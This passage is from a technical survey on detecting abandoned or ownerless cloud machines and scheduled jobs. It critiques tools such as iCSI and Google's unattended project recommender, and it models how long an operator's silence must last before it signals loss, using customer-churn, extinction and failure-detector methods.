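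iCSI's published precision of 0.81 is for the machines it labels "active", not the ones it flags as inactive. The table gives the precision of those flags, calculated from the other figures by assuming that 472 of the 750 machines were really active, which fits iCSI's published recall.

| Tool | Useful machines wrongly flagged | Useless machines missed, of 278 | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
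| iCSI | 47 | About 100 | About 79% |
| Pleco | 115 | About 160 | About 51% |
| Garbo | 127 | About 170 | About 46% |

About 37% of the machines were useless, so flagging them at random would have given a precision of 37%. Pleco did only moderately better here, though it reached 72% in its own test. This is partly because around 30% of the active machines had no connections to other machines, so a graph of connections gives little information about them. The comparison also comes from iCSI's developers, and Pleco's performance depends heavily on how many knowledge modules it has.

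These reconstructed figures are approximate because the published ones don't quite agree. For example, the network check can only change a verdict from inactive to active, but the paper reports a larger gain in precision from it than such a change could produce. Unlike the Pleco study, the paper doesn't describe any correction of users' labels, so some of the 47 errors may be useless machines whose users said they needed them.

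iCSI has two weaknesses that matter for scheduled jobs. It collects data every four hours, using commands that list the programs and connections present at that moment. If it collects at midnight and four o'clock, it will never see a ten-minute job that starts at two, however many nights it watches. The second weakness concerns machines that fit none of the four main purposes. For those, iCSI relies on daytime logins and signs of manual maintenance, which unattended automation lacks by design.

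The network check can instead miss forgotten jobs. A forgotten job that still queries a live customer database, as Buffer's birthday task did, is connected to an active machine, so iCSI would probably classify it as active.

### Recommendations that allow for mistakes

iCSI doesn't recommend deleting everything it flags. It recommends termination for machines that meet all four of the opening rules or score exactly 0, and suspension for those that score above 0 but no more than 0.5. If a machine in that second range is running significant programs, iCSI suggests moving it to a smaller, cheaper size. The owner makes the final decision. This is a sensible arrangement, because a job on a smaller machine will usually still run, if more slowly, while a job on a terminated machine won't run at all.

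Kim and colleagues also penalized wrong recommendations when estimating savings. For each kind of recommendation, the penalty was the total cost of the machines that wrongly received it, multiplied by a weight that was highest for termination and lowest for resizing. They added these penalties to the cost of the active machines to get the total cost. If every owner followed every recommendation, iCSI would save 23% of the cloud bill by this measure, compared with 11% for Pleco and 9% for Garbo.

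The paper doesn't give the weights, so readers can't tell how much the savings depend on them. Basing the penalty on the machine's price is also questionable, because payroll may run on one of a company's cheapest machines, and stopping it would cost far more than the machine does.

### Finding patterns without labels

Collecting labels from hundreds of owners is slow, and the labels may be wrong. Yang and colleagues tried to do without them. They took about 30 days of readings from each machine and used an algorithm to sort the readings into four clusters of similar behaviour. They called the cluster with the lowest typical readings the inactive phase and the other three the active phase. Median processor use in the inactive phase was 1.1%.

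The algorithm looks for the assignment that best fits the readings, but it adds a penalty of 4 each time a machine moves from one cluster to another. The penalty prevents the result from switching rapidly back and forth between phases, but it also makes short jobs harder to detect. An isolated burst needs one switch into the active phase and another out of it, so it counts as activity only if the active cluster fits it better by more than 8 in log-likelihood.

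Yang and colleagues then classified each machine by its last seven days. They found 35.6% were non-productive (inactive throughout), 27.2% alternated between phases, and 37.2% were constantly productive. Using fixed limits like those of the cloud providers identified only 1.1% as non-productive, all of which the new method also flagged.

The 35.6% may include machines that are still needed but work only once a month, like the payroll machine from the first section. If payroll runs on the 28th, the seven-day window includes that run until about the 4th of the next month. The machine then counts as non-productive for about 23 days. Yang and colleagues planned to run the classification once a week, so about three out of four checks would recommend removing the machine. They already had 30 days of data for every machine, and using all of it would have protected most monthly jobs.

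Yang and colleagues call 35.6% reasonable because earlier work, including Koomey and Taylor's, put the share of unproductive servers above 30%. This is weak support, because two methods can flag the same share of machines without flagging the same machines, and a week of low activity is a much easier standard to meet than six months of none. The researchers also considered the share of non-productive machines when they chose the number of clusters, so the figure partly reflects that choice.

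The better evidence comes from 41 flagged machines whose owners were asked about them. The owners began retiring nine, began resizing four and said 18 were necessary. The other ten had no reported outcome. If the resized machines count as useful, only nine of the 31 machines with reported outcomes were flagged correctly, a precision of 29%. Even if the other ten were all useless, the precision would be 46%.

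Owners' reluctance probably makes these figures too low. In the Pleco study, owners at first recognised only 10 of 18 useless machines. At that rate, the nine machines that owners agreed to retire here would imply about 16 useless ones, or roughly half of the settled cases. Even that proportion is a poor basis for switching anything off automatically, and Yang and colleagues required the responsible team to accept each recommendation first.

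Some of the mistakes occurred because the method measured processor and memory use as a percentage of capacity, so a small but necessary job on an oversized machine looked like inactivity. Yang and colleagues planned to switch to absolute amounts and to start collecting logins, running programs and network connections, much as iCSI had done.

### What a regular schedule adds

Yang and colleagues looked for repeating patterns in machines that alternate between phases by calculating how often each machine was inactive at each hour of the day or on each day of the week. One machine was inactive more than 90% of the time between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., so they suggested switching it off during those hours.

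A 90% inactivity rule can still stop a useful job. A job that runs at two in the morning every fortnight leaves its machine inactive at that hour on about 93% of nights, which is enough to meet the rule. Switching the machine off overnight would stop the job every time, and people might not notice until its output failed to arrive.

Regular timing is good evidence that a schedule or another program starts the work. It also helps a detector avoid concluding that a program has stopped for good when it is only between runs. But as Buffer's birthday task shows, a program can run exactly on schedule for five years without that being evidence that anyone wants the result.

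### Newer tools

Recent research has mostly moved from finding useless machines to sizing useful ones. Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026), in *CLOUDADV*, forecast the demand on seven production machines and had a language model recommend a size for each. In simulation, the recommendations cut the monthly cost from about $1,503 to $708. But the system can only recommend keeping, enlarging or shrinking a machine, so it would recommend shrinking a useless machine rather than shutting it down. It never goes below half the current size in one step. *Right-sizing Recommendations (RSR)* (2026) also concerns sizing, and its experiments use machines that ran for at least 29 days in a row.

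Language models can also gather some of the evidence. *FinOps Agent* (2025) describes an agent that retrieves data from several sources, combines it and drafts recommendations for cutting cloud costs. With the better models, it performed about as well as a human practitioner. An agent like this could save an auditor time, but it would have the same difficulty as a human if the data doesn't record who wants a program's output.

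*Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) is the work most relevant to Pleco's approach. It builds a dependency graph from events in the operating system's kernel, without reading any application's configuration. This could remove the need for a separate knowledge module for each kind of application. In three minutes of recording, it identified all 20 services in a test system and 32 links between them. However, the researchers built the test system themselves and sent it requests at a steady rate, and they say they have no evidence about rarely used links. A three-minute recording made at a random time has less than a 1% chance of capturing any part of a ten-minute nightly job.

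## Signs that an operator is still there

Even a complete record of a program's traffic would not show whether someone is still in charge of it. That evidence has to come from staff lists, account records, bills and what people do when the program breaks. Google Cloud's unattended project recommender uses some of this evidence alongside activity data, and its documentation describes most of its rules.

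### How Google Cloud's recommender decides

A Google Cloud project holds a customer's machines, databases, files and access permissions. For each project, Google Cloud collects data on network traffic, billing, the cloud services in use, API calls (requests that programs send each other) and the activity of the people listed as owners. It examines the last 30 days by default, and customers can extend this to as many as 365.

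The recommender can make two suggestions:

- It suggests reviewing or deleting a project that had low usage in the window and no use of OAuth tokens in the past 180 days. An OAuth token is a string that gives a program temporary access to an API.
- It suggests a new owner for a project with high usage if every listed owner has either left the company or done nothing on the project for 90 days.

The token condition probably exists because some projects are meant to have little activity. In *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender*, Melnyk and Inamov (2021) give the example of a "shell" project that only holds a token.

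The deletion rule has no separate condition about owners, so an engineer who checks a quiet project every week can get the same suggestion as a company whose engineer left years ago. Only the second rule tests for a missing operator, and it covers only busy projects. The recommender makes neither suggestion for a project with low usage, a recently used token and no remaining owner.

The second rule can also misjudge a pipeline that hasn't needed attention for 90 days, since its owners would count as inactive. The owners can easily correct that mistake by replying that they are still there. A more serious problem is that the rule applies to projects with "user owners assigned". Read literally, this excludes a busy project with no person listed as an owner, which may be the kind of project that most needs one.

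### The lowest tenth

In organisations with more than 50 projects, Google considers a project's usage low if it "falls within 10% of usage activity" relative to the rest of the organisation. This could mean the lowest tenth of the ranking, or usage below a tenth of some typical level that the documentation doesn't define.

The recommender reports a usage percentile for each project, and the threshold seems more likely to be the lowest tenth. In GCP Podcast's *Active Assist and Resource Lifecycle Management with Sharon Fang and Michael Sudakovitch*, Sudakovitch, a security engineer at Uber, calls the threshold a "static percentile". Uber wanted to be able to change it to the 5th or 15th percentile.

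If that reading is right, an organisation with 1,000 projects will get about 100 low-usage candidates however many are abandoned. If only 20 are abandoned, at least 80 of the candidates are false positives. If 300 are abandoned, the rule misses at least 200 of them. In the first case, deleting all 20 abandoned projects would barely shorten the list, because the lowest tenth of the remaining 980 is still 98 projects. The token condition will remove some candidates, but how many depends on how the organisation uses tokens.

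Smaller organisations get fixed limits instead. A project has low usage if it averages fewer than 100 API calls a day, uses no service except logging, and scores zero on every other measure. This rule can return an empty list, as it should when nothing is abandoned. A company that grew from 49 projects to 51 could go from no candidates to about five, even if its existing projects hadn't changed.

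Ranking also makes the longer window less useful. Most of the usage measures are daily averages, so a project used on only one day a year would probably rank near the bottom even with a 365-day window. If that day's work uses a token, the token condition protects the project for about half the year. Sudakovitch recalled "just a handful" of false positives at Uber, such as projects used about once a year.

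A handful is encouraging, but Sudakovitch gave no counts, and Uber started with projects that had both very low usage and high carbon emissions, the ones it was most confident about. Melnyk and Inamov quote a security officer at the sports retailer Decathlon, which deleted 775 projects after testing the feature, "and no one complained". The lack of complaints doesn't prove that nobody needed the projects. Customers have 30 days to restore a deleted project, but the owner of an annual tax job might not miss it for eleven months.

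The alternative to a tool like this is to wait for teams to clean up after themselves, which can also lead to errors. Teams at Uber took between six months and a year to delete unused projects, according to *DevOps Awards winner Uber on building engineering sustainability* (Sudakovitch, 2023). In a few cases, people deleted a project by mistake and had to recreate it.

### What each human signal is worth

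A signal helps only if it tends to differ between programs with an operator and programs without one. The table compares what each would usually show.

| Signal | Operator present and content | Operator lost | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | Often none, because the program needs none | None, unless a script still uses the old account | A recent login by a person is good evidence of an operator; no login is weak evidence of a lost one |
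| Configuration changes | Few, if the program is stable | None by a person, though automatic changes may continue | Depends on how often people change similar programs |
| Listed owner's employment | Still employed, or gone after an unrecorded handover | Usually gone, or in a different job | Strong only if the company keeps its ownership records current |
| Renewal of expiring credentials | A person or a program renews them | Manual renewals stop and automatic ones continue | Strong if a person has to do it |
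| Use of the output | Usually continues | May continue | Shows whether anyone wants the program, not whether it has an operator |
| Automatic payment | Continues | Continues until the card or account closes | Very weak |
| Repair after a failure | Usually happens | Happens only if the fault clears by itself | Potentially the strongest, if somebody receives the alert |

A recent login may not mean that a person is still there, because programs log in too. The University of Minnesota's *GitHub Enterprise Server Community Guidelines* treat an account as dormant if it is more than 90 days old, doesn't belong to a site administrator, and has had no activity in the last 90 days. Activity includes any use of access tokens or SSH keys, which let a script sign in without a password. This rule is a sensible way to avoid suspending accounts that are in use, but a nightly script that signs in with a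 former employee's token would keep that person's account active indefinitely. A detector that uses logins, as iCSI does, should distinguish logins by people from logins by scripts.

Changes to a program's code have the same weakness. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, and its GitHub Actions service runs automated jobs called workflows. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, GitHub disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without repository activity. *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes an inactive copy of the OpenSSL security library whose scheduled runs used 626 hours of computing in 2024 before this rule stopped them. The same rule would stop a useful weekly job in a finished project that nobody needs to edit. To avoid this, some developers use a workflow that saves an empty change every few weeks. The empty changes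 show that somebody wanted the job when they set up the workflow, but the changes will continue after that person leaves.

### When the listed owner leaves

Employment status looks like the most direct evidence, and companies already keep the records. In Power Automate, Microsoft's service for automating office tasks, administrators can run a script that checks everyone with owner or editing rights to a task against the company directory. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* defines a task as orphaned if none of them are in the directory. This catches the clearest cases, but a task passes if even one co-owner remains, including someone who got editing rights years ago just to correct a typo.

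The opposite mistake is probably more common with old programs. Suppose 15% of a company's staff leave each year. After five years, about 56% of the people who created jobs in a given year will have left (1 − 0.85⁵). If teams keep running those jobs but never update the owner field, more than half of the healthy ones will list someone who has left. The creator's departure would then be less than twice as common among ownerless jobs as among healthy ones, so it is weak evidence that a job is ownerless.

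A program doesn't reliably stop when its owner leaves. Microsoft warns that an orphaned task may fail if its connections depend on the former employee's account. On GitHub, removing someone from an organisation doesn't stop the scheduled workflows that run under that person's name, because those depend on whether the user account itself is still active. So a running job doesn't show that its owner still works there, and a team may still want a job that has stopped.

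Expiring credentials can act as an accidental check on whether anyone is still around. CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software, requires a scheduled workflow to have at least one active follower with a valid token. If all the followers have left or their tokens have expired, the schedule stops silently after three failed attempts, according to CircleCI's *Scheduled Workflow Stopped Running With No Config Changes*. Many companies prevent this by running scheduled jobs under a service account, which makes the jobs more reliable but removes the check.

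### Use and payment

A program isn't abandoned if people still use its output, but it may be ownerless, like the ddd debugger front end. Google's recommender records how many distinct API clients a project has each day, which could help distinguish abandoned programs from ownerless ones still in use. But a client may itself be a forgotten program, which is the problem Pleco tried to solve.

Payment is weaker evidence of an operator than use is, because people pay for things they have forgotten. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied ten consumer subscription services using records from a large American payment-card network. When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber usually has to enter new details or lose the subscription. In the two months around a replacement, the services lost an average of 8% of their original subscribers per month, compared with 2% in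 other months.

That difference suggests many subscribers had been paying for something they wouldn't have actively chosen to keep. Some may have wanted to stay but not enough to type in a new card number, and the data can't separate this from inattention. When the researchers' model attributes everything to inattention, it estimates that subscribers made an active choice in only about 18% of months on average.

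These figures describe individuals spending their own money, so they don't transfer directly to company software. If anything, companies are probably less attentive, because a single central account often pays for thousands of programs and nobody decides each month whether to renew each one. A person updating the card for one particular program is much better evidence that an operator is still there than a hundred automatic payments.

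### When a program breaks

While a program runs without trouble, its operator has no reason to step in, so the records look the same whether or not the operator is still there. A failure gives an operator who is still there a reason to act. A month in which a job stayed broken and nobody touched it should therefore be much stronger evidence that the operator is gone than a month in which the job worked.

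The best evidence on this comes from *Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026), which examined 30.9 million workflow runs in 43,936 public GitHub repositories over 238 days. It found 710,654 failing streaks, meaning unbroken series of failed runs with a success before and after. About 18% began with a scheduled run. Half of all streaks ended within about two hours, and only 4.5% lasted more than a week.

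If every failure without an operator lasted more than a week, and only 4.5% of those with an operator did, a failure that long would be about 22 times as likely without an operator. That ratio is too high for scheduled jobs. The 4.5% includes workflows that run whenever somebody changes the code, and these get many chances to recover in a day. A weekly job can't recover in less than a week, even if somebody fixes it within minutes. Counting failed runs therefore makes more sense than counting days.

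Live projects often leave scheduled jobs broken, which is the more serious problem. In 74.4% of scheduled jobs' failing streaks that lasted more than a week, the project received new commits (saved changes to the repository) while the job was still failing. Some of those commits may have come from automated tools, since the study counted changes rather than people. Still, most of these projects were evidently not dead. Every streak in the count ended in a success, because the study excluded those still under way when the data ended.

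Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues suggest that an active team may leave a job broken for a week because it may not know about the failure. According to GitHub's *Notifications for workflow runs*, notices about a scheduled workflow go to the user who created it, or to whoever last changed its schedule or switched it back on. If that person has left or turned notifications off, the remaining colleagues may hear nothing. In that case, the failure shows that the alert no longer reaches anyone, but the program may still have an operator.

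Other teams know about a failure and leave it anyway. *Beyond the YAML File* (Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman, 2026) examined 21 repositories and found that developers most often repaired failures immediately, but some waited a day or more and others ignored them. In one project, a contributor wrote that "CI failures are expected and I will fix them soon" (CI, or continuous integration, is automatic building and testing). A written reply like that is better evidence of an operator than any of the statistics. A team may also ignore a failure because it no longer wants the job, which then belongs in the "unwanted but owned" row of the first section's table.

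### Recovery without a repair

A program can also recover without anyone's help. In 72.6% of cases where a scheduled run ended a failing streak, nobody had changed the repository since the last failed run. The researchers read the logs of a sample of 100 streaks and found that those that ended without a repository change were most often caused by a network problem or an outside service. Someone might have fixed a few of these outside the repository, for example by renewing a password, but a recovery alone is poor evidence that an operator is present.

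A success straight after a code edit is better evidence of a repair when it follows many failures in a row. On unchanged code, the next run succeeded 57.7% of the time after a single failure, but only 3.5% of the time after six or more. So if a job fails ten times and then works straight after somebody edits its code, the edit was probably a repair. The 3.5% applies to each new run, though, so an hourly job has many more chances to recover by itself than a monthly one.

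The study can't show how often programs without an operator stay broken, so the comparison is incomplete. It covered only repositories with at least 100 stars (a mark of users' interest) and 300 commits. Abandoned workflows would most likely be among the 6% that failed on every run or those still failing when the data ended, and the researchers didn't try to find out who was responsible for them.

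### Making sure somebody gets the alert

Missed-run alerts make the failure test more useful. A scheduled job sends a short message each time it runs, and a monitoring service raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. Unlike a normal error report, this works even when the job never starts. According to Sentry's *Job Monitoring*, customers can assign a monitor to a team or to one person, who is notified if the monitor stays broken. A team is the safer choice because other members can still receive the alert if one resigns.

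Automatic limits on alerts can weaken the evidence again. According to Sentry's *Crons Troubleshooting*, the service may mark a monitor as broken or mute it after 14 days of continuous failure. This is reasonable for people who are tired of alarms, but a lack of response after muting is weak evidence that the operator is gone. A detector should record whether anyone acknowledged the alert before it was muted.

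In Power Automate, "Suspended" means that the service stopped a task after repeated failures, while "Off" generally means that a person switched it off, according to Microsoft's *Fix connection failures*. An "Off" label therefore suggests that someone was still making decisions about the task when it stopped, whereas a suspended task may have had no operator by then.

Before concluding from a job's long failure that its operator is gone, an administrator should check that the alert went to someone who still works there. If a current team received it and did nothing through several scheduled runs, the job is probably unwanted. If it went to a closed mailbox, the administrator has learned very little and should send the alert to someone else.

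The failure test also can't reveal abandonment when a program never breaks or when an AI agent repairs its own faults. A task that runs perfectly for five years will pass even if everyone has forgotten it.

### Combining the signals

Since each signal is weak or unreliable by itself, it makes sense to combine them. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal by dividing how often it appears in programs without an operator by how often it appears in programs with one. A ratio of 1 means the signal is useless. The formula in the first section works the same way, with silence having a ratio of 1/*s*. If the signals are independent within each group, their ratios can simply be multiplied:

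odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose a company has 10,000 scheduled jobs that have each failed at least once in the past year. Of these, 100 have no operator and 9,900 have one, so the prior odds that a job has no operator are 1 to 99.

| Signal | Jobs without an operator | Jobs with an operator | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed owner still works at the company | 80% | 4% | 20 |
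| Nobody has changed the configuration in a year | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| The latest failure went unrepaired for a month | 90% | 9% | 10 |

For a job with all three signals, the odds become 1/99 × 20 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3 to 1, which is a probability of about 75%. About 65 of the 100 jobs without an operator would show all three signals, as would about 21 of the 9,900 with one. The 75% is the probability that the job is ownerless, not that it is abandoned.

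The 75% is almost certainly too high, because the signals aren't independent. If failure notices go only to the listed owner, that person's departure makes an unrepaired failure more likely even when the rest of the team is still there. Suppose that among jobs with an operator but no remaining listed owner, 45% of failures go unrepaired for a month, rather than 9%. The number of such jobs with all three signals then rises from 21 to 107, and the probability falls to about 38%. Once the listed owner is known to have left, the unrepaired failure has a ratio of only 2, so multiplying by 10 counts much of the same evidence twice.

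The configuration signal could overlap in the same way, since a job whose main author has left probably gets fewer edits. If 90% of those jobs went a year without a change, instead of 60%, the probability would fall again, to about 29%. The signals may also be correlated among the ownerless jobs, which would raise the probability, but not by much. Only 80 of the 100 ownerless jobs have no remaining listed owner, so even if all 80 showed the other two signals, the probability would rise only from 38% to about 43%.

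To find out how much the signals overlap, a company could audit only the jobs whose listed owners have all left. A random sample of 400 of all its jobs would contain about four without an operator, which is too few to learn from. About 17% of the jobs whose listed owners have left have no operator, so a sample of 200 of them would contain about 34 without an operator and 166 that another person or team still runs. Comparing how often failures went unrepaired in each group would give the ratio to use when the listed owners have left.

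## How long a silence must last before it counts

Most of the rules described so far apply one time limit to everyone. For example, Google Cloud treats a project owner as inactive after 90 days. But three months without a visit is unusual for an operator who used to visit every week and normal for one who visits once a year. A visit here is any sign that a person has attended to the program, such as a login, an edit or a reply to an alert. Logins by scripts don't count.

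### A simple model of visits and losses

Suppose an operator visits *v* times a year on average, at random moments, and has a constant yearly risk *m* of leaving for good without a successor. The chance that the operator has neither left nor visited again within *x* years of the latest visit is e^(−(*v*+*m*)*x*).

A silence of *t* years can come about in two ways. In the first, the operator left at some moment *x* without having visited again. The chance of that happening within a short interval d*x* is *m* e^(−(*v*+*m*)*x*) d*x*, and adding up all the intervals from 0 to *t* gives

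A = *m*/(*v*+*m*) × (1 − e^(−(*v*+*m*)*t*))

In the second, the operator is still there and simply hasn't visited, which has probability

B = e^(−(*v*+*m*)*t*)

The probability that the operator of a silent program has gone, leaving it ownerless, is therefore A/(A+B).

The table uses an invented loss rate of *m* = 0.1 a year, so roughly one operator in ten disappears each year. Its last two columns come from solving the formula for time. The silence needed to reach a probability *q* is ln(1 + (*v*+*m*)/*m* × *q*/(1−*q*)) / (*v*+*m*).

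| Operator's visits | Lost, after 3 months | Lost, after 1 year | Lost, after 3 years | Silence needed for 50% | Silence needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Monthly | 14% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 5 months | 7 months |
| Yearly | 2.8% | 15% | 70% | 2.3 years | 4.2 years |
| Never | 2.5% | 9.5% | 26% | 6.9 years | 23 years |

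A three-month limit would work well for weekly visitors, but about 97% of the yearly visitors it flagged would still be there. A three-year limit would be safer for yearly visitors, but it would leave a weekly visitor's program running for almost three years after the evidence of abandonment was overwhelming.

Silence is not evidence of abandonment for a program that nobody is meant to visit. With *v* = 0, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−*mt*), the chance that any operator would have left by time *t*. The 26% after three years is that background risk. Evidence about such a program has to come from elsewhere, such as whether anyone repairs it when it breaks.

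The limit also varies between visitors when it is counted in missed visits instead of days. A weekly visitor has to miss about six visits before the probability that it has left reaches 50%, and a yearly visitor only a little over two. The yearly visitor has roughly a 10% chance of leaving between visits, compared with about 0.2% for the weekly visitor, so a few missed visits are more likely to be chance for the weekly visitor than for the yearly one.

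The formula in the first section, *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *s*), gives a higher answer for the yearly visitor. After three years, *b* is 26% and *s* is e^(−3), or 5%, which makes the probability 88% instead of 70%. It is higher because the formula assumes that every ownerless program has been silent for the whole period, but an operator who left in the third year would probably have visited during the first two.

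The loss rate *m* matters most for the people who visit least. A yearly visitor who has been silent for three years would have a 28% probability of being lost if *m* were 0.02, and 92% if it were 0.3. For a weekly visitor who has been silent for three months, the probability is above 99% at either rate. To judge rarely visited programs, an organisation therefore needs to estimate how often its operators disappear, which it can do from repeated audits.

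### Customers who leave without notice

Shops have the same problem. A customer without a contract never cancels, so the shop sees only that the purchases have stopped. Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo (1987), in *Counting Your Customers*, set out to count the customers who were still active. Their model, known as Pareto/NBD, assumes random purchases at a steady rate until the customer leaves for good. Fader and Hardie (2005), in *A Note on Deriving the Pareto/NBD Model and Related Expressions*, trace its formula for the chance that a customer is still active. In the notation used here it is

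1 / (1 + *m*/(*v*+*m*) × (e^((*v*+*m*)*t*) − 1))

This equals B/(A+B), so the simple model above is the part of theirs that describes a single customer with known rates.

A shop doesn't know any customer's purchase rate or the rate at which that customer is likely to stop buying for good. Pareto/NBD lets both rates vary between customers and describes the spread of each with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. The shop fits these curves to its whole customer base, using three numbers for each customer: the number of repeat purchases, the time of the last one, and how long the shop has been watching.

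Ignoring the spread in visit rates can greatly overstate the chance that an operator has gone. Suppose half of a company's programs get monthly visits and the other half never get any, and a new program has gone a year since its set-up without a visit. Using the average rate of six visits a year (*v* = 6) in the formula gives an 88% chance that the operator has gone. Treating the two groups separately gives 10%. A year of silence is so unusual for a program that gets monthly visits that this one almost certainly belongs to the group nobody visits, where silence is very weak evidence that the operator has gone.

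Fader, Hardie and Lee (2003), in *“Counting Your Customers” the Easy Way*, changed one assumption to make the model easier to compute. In their version, a customer can leave only immediately after a repeat purchase, so anyone who has never made one counts as active forever. A detector built on this version would never flag a job as abandoned if nobody had touched it since its creation. Ghosh and Schein (2026), in *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models*, point out that this version also implies that frequent buyers leave sooner. It would be odd if frequent visits made a program lose its operator faster, so the 1987 version suits this problem better.

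Fader and colleagues tested both versions on 2,357 customers of the online music shop CDNOW, fitting them to 39 weeks of purchases and forecasting the next 39. Both forecast total sales well; the original model was 2% too low and the new one 4%. The 1,411 customers who made no repeat purchase in the first period made 334 purchases in the second, 18% of the total. The original model underestimated this group's purchases, predicting about 200, while the new one predicted about 325.

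The test checks predicted purchases, since nobody can observe the moment a customer leaves. That is good enough for a shop, because a customer who will never buy again is lost whatever the reason. But an operator who never visits again may still be responsible for a program and ready to repair it. The success of these models is therefore good evidence for using them on operators who normally visit, but no evidence for using them on programs designed to be left alone.

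### Species that nobody has seen lately

Biologists usually can't observe the death of the last member of a species either, and they used to rely on fixed time limits. Smith and Solow (2011), in *Missing and presumed lost*, mention a rule that declared a species extinct after 50 years without a sighting. According to *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach*, Andrew Solow introduced the statistical treatment of sighting records to conservation biology in 1993.

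The simplest test assumes a constant sighting rate. If a species was present throughout a period of length *T*, each of its *n* sightings was equally likely to fall anywhere in that period. The chance that all of them fell no later than the actual last sighting, at time *t*ₙ, is

*p* = (*t*ₙ/*T*)ⁿ

A small *p* means that such a long final gap would be surprising if the species still existed. If the records begin with a sighting, the count excludes it.

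If a program has five years of records and its last visit came at the end of year four, *p* is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, with ten visits. With three, it is 0.8³, or 0.51, so a year of silence would be unremarkable. Three visits give much less evidence than ten of how often visits normally happen. For a program with a single visit, one year after set-up, *p* wouldn't fall to the conventional 0.05 until twenty years after set-up.

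The value of *p* doesn't account for how often operators disappear, so a *p* of 0.11 doesn't mean there is an 89% chance that the operator has gone. Ten visits in four years is 2.5 a year, and with *m* = 0.1 the earlier formula gives a 32% chance of loss after a year of silence. For the program with three visits, it gives 14%, not far above the background risk of 9.5%.

Sightings also depend on how hard people look. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* describes a snail in the Seychelles that nobody recorded after 1997, even in exhaustive surveys in 2005 and 2006, until it reappeared in 2014. Incomplete logs can similarly make software look abandoned when it is still in use. A company that only started recording logins this year has no evidence about last year's visits.

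### Detectors that learn from past gaps

Distributed computing has a faster version of the problem. Machines that work together send each other short "heartbeat" messages, and a machine whose messages stop may have crashed or may only have a slow connection. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the fixed time limit with a level of suspicion that depends on recent gaps. The detector fits a normal distribution to those gaps and calculates

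φ = −log₁₀(chance that a working machine's next heartbeat would take longer than this)

Suspecting a machine at φ = 1 should be a mistake about 10% of the time, at φ = 2 about 1%, and at φ = 3 about 0.1%. If a nightly job's finishing time has a standard deviation of five minutes, φ reaches 3 when the job is about 15 minutes late. For a quarterly job with a standard deviation of one day, φ reaches 3 when the job is about three days late. Current software still uses this method, for example in Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* and Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*.

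Those error rates are accurate only if the fitted curve matches the real delays. Hayashibara and colleagues sent almost six million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over a week, about ten a second, and lost 0.4% of them. They describe losing a single heartbeat as normal on that connection. Yet single losses kept causing false suspicions until the threshold was somewhere between 8 and 12, even though at φ = 8 a false suspicion should happen only about once in 100 million heartbeats. The normal curve fits ordinary delays fairly well but badly underestimates how often the rare long delays that cause false suspicions occur.

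The method also needs far more history than most operators provide. The main tests used a window of 1,000 past heartbeats and excluded the warm-up period before it was full. A monthly visitor would take 83 years to fill that window. Even the smallest window tested, 20 heartbeats, would take 20 months to fill, and smaller windows produced more mistakes. The method is therefore suitable for detecting that a frequent job has stopped, but much less suitable for judging whether the person behind it has gone.

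### Visits that don't come at random

The silence model assumes that visits arrive at random, like calls at a switchboard. Ghosh and Schein note that nearly all customer models assume the same, although real purchases can be more regular or more "clumpy".

Regular visits make lateness more informative. Suppose one operator visits at random, about once a year, while another visits every January to renew a certificate, with a standard deviation of one month. Eleven months after the last visit, the chance of loss is 14% for the first operator and about 10% for the second. At fifteen months, it is 21% for the first and about 99% for the second. *Predicting Customer Lifetime Values* (2021) makes this point about overdue regular customers and reports that a version of Pareto/NBD that allows for regularity forecasts individual purchases better than the standard one, especially for people who used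 to buy often and then stopped.

Clustered visits cause the opposite error. An engineer who logs in twelve times during one week of repairs each year averages one visit a month, so after six months of silence the model would give a 78% chance of loss. If each burst counts as one visit, the engineer visits once a year and the chance falls to 6%. Grouping visits that are only days apart is therefore a sensible step before estimating any rate.

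Seasonal work needs a different correction. According to *Customer-Base Analysis and Latent Attrition Models*, the standard customer models can't account for a high season because they use only the three numbers listed above. It credits Bachmann, Meierer and Näf (2021) with an extension in which both rates can change over time. For a single program, the simplest fix is to replace *v* × *t* with *K*, the average number of visits an operator who is still there would have made during the silent months. The chance that such an operator would have made none is e^(−*K*). A tax program that people visit only in April has a *K* of about zero from May to March, so silence in those eleven months is little evidence that the operator has left, but an April without a visit is evidence.

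Holidays can be handled the same way, by leaving out the days on which nobody would have visited. Longer absences are harder.

### Operators who come back

In the model, every loss is permanent. Calefato, Gerosa and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Come Back to Contribute?*, show how often that is wrong for open-source developers. They studied 538 core developers in 18 organisations on GitHub and set a limit for each developer based on their recent pauses between days with code contributions. A pause counted as unusual if it exceeded the upper quartile by more than three times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the pauses). For a developer whose middle half of pauses runs from one to four days, the limit is 4 + 3 × 3, or 13 days. In two of their examples, the limits were 30 and 86 days.

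The researchers still used a fixed limit to decide when somebody was "gone". They tried three months and then six, but both produced too many departures followed by returns, so they settled on twelve. Even then, about 46% of the transitions from the "gone" state were returns. The true share may be higher, because most of the year-long absences were still under way when the data ended.

Some developers also disagreed that they had left. The researchers showed 17 developers some of their own past breaks. Of the five breaks labelled "gone", the developers agreed with the label for only one. One wrote, "I'm still around, just no time to code or contribute". Five cases are very few, and developers who answer a survey are more likely to still be around than those who don't. But the comment also describes the operator of unattended automation fairly well.

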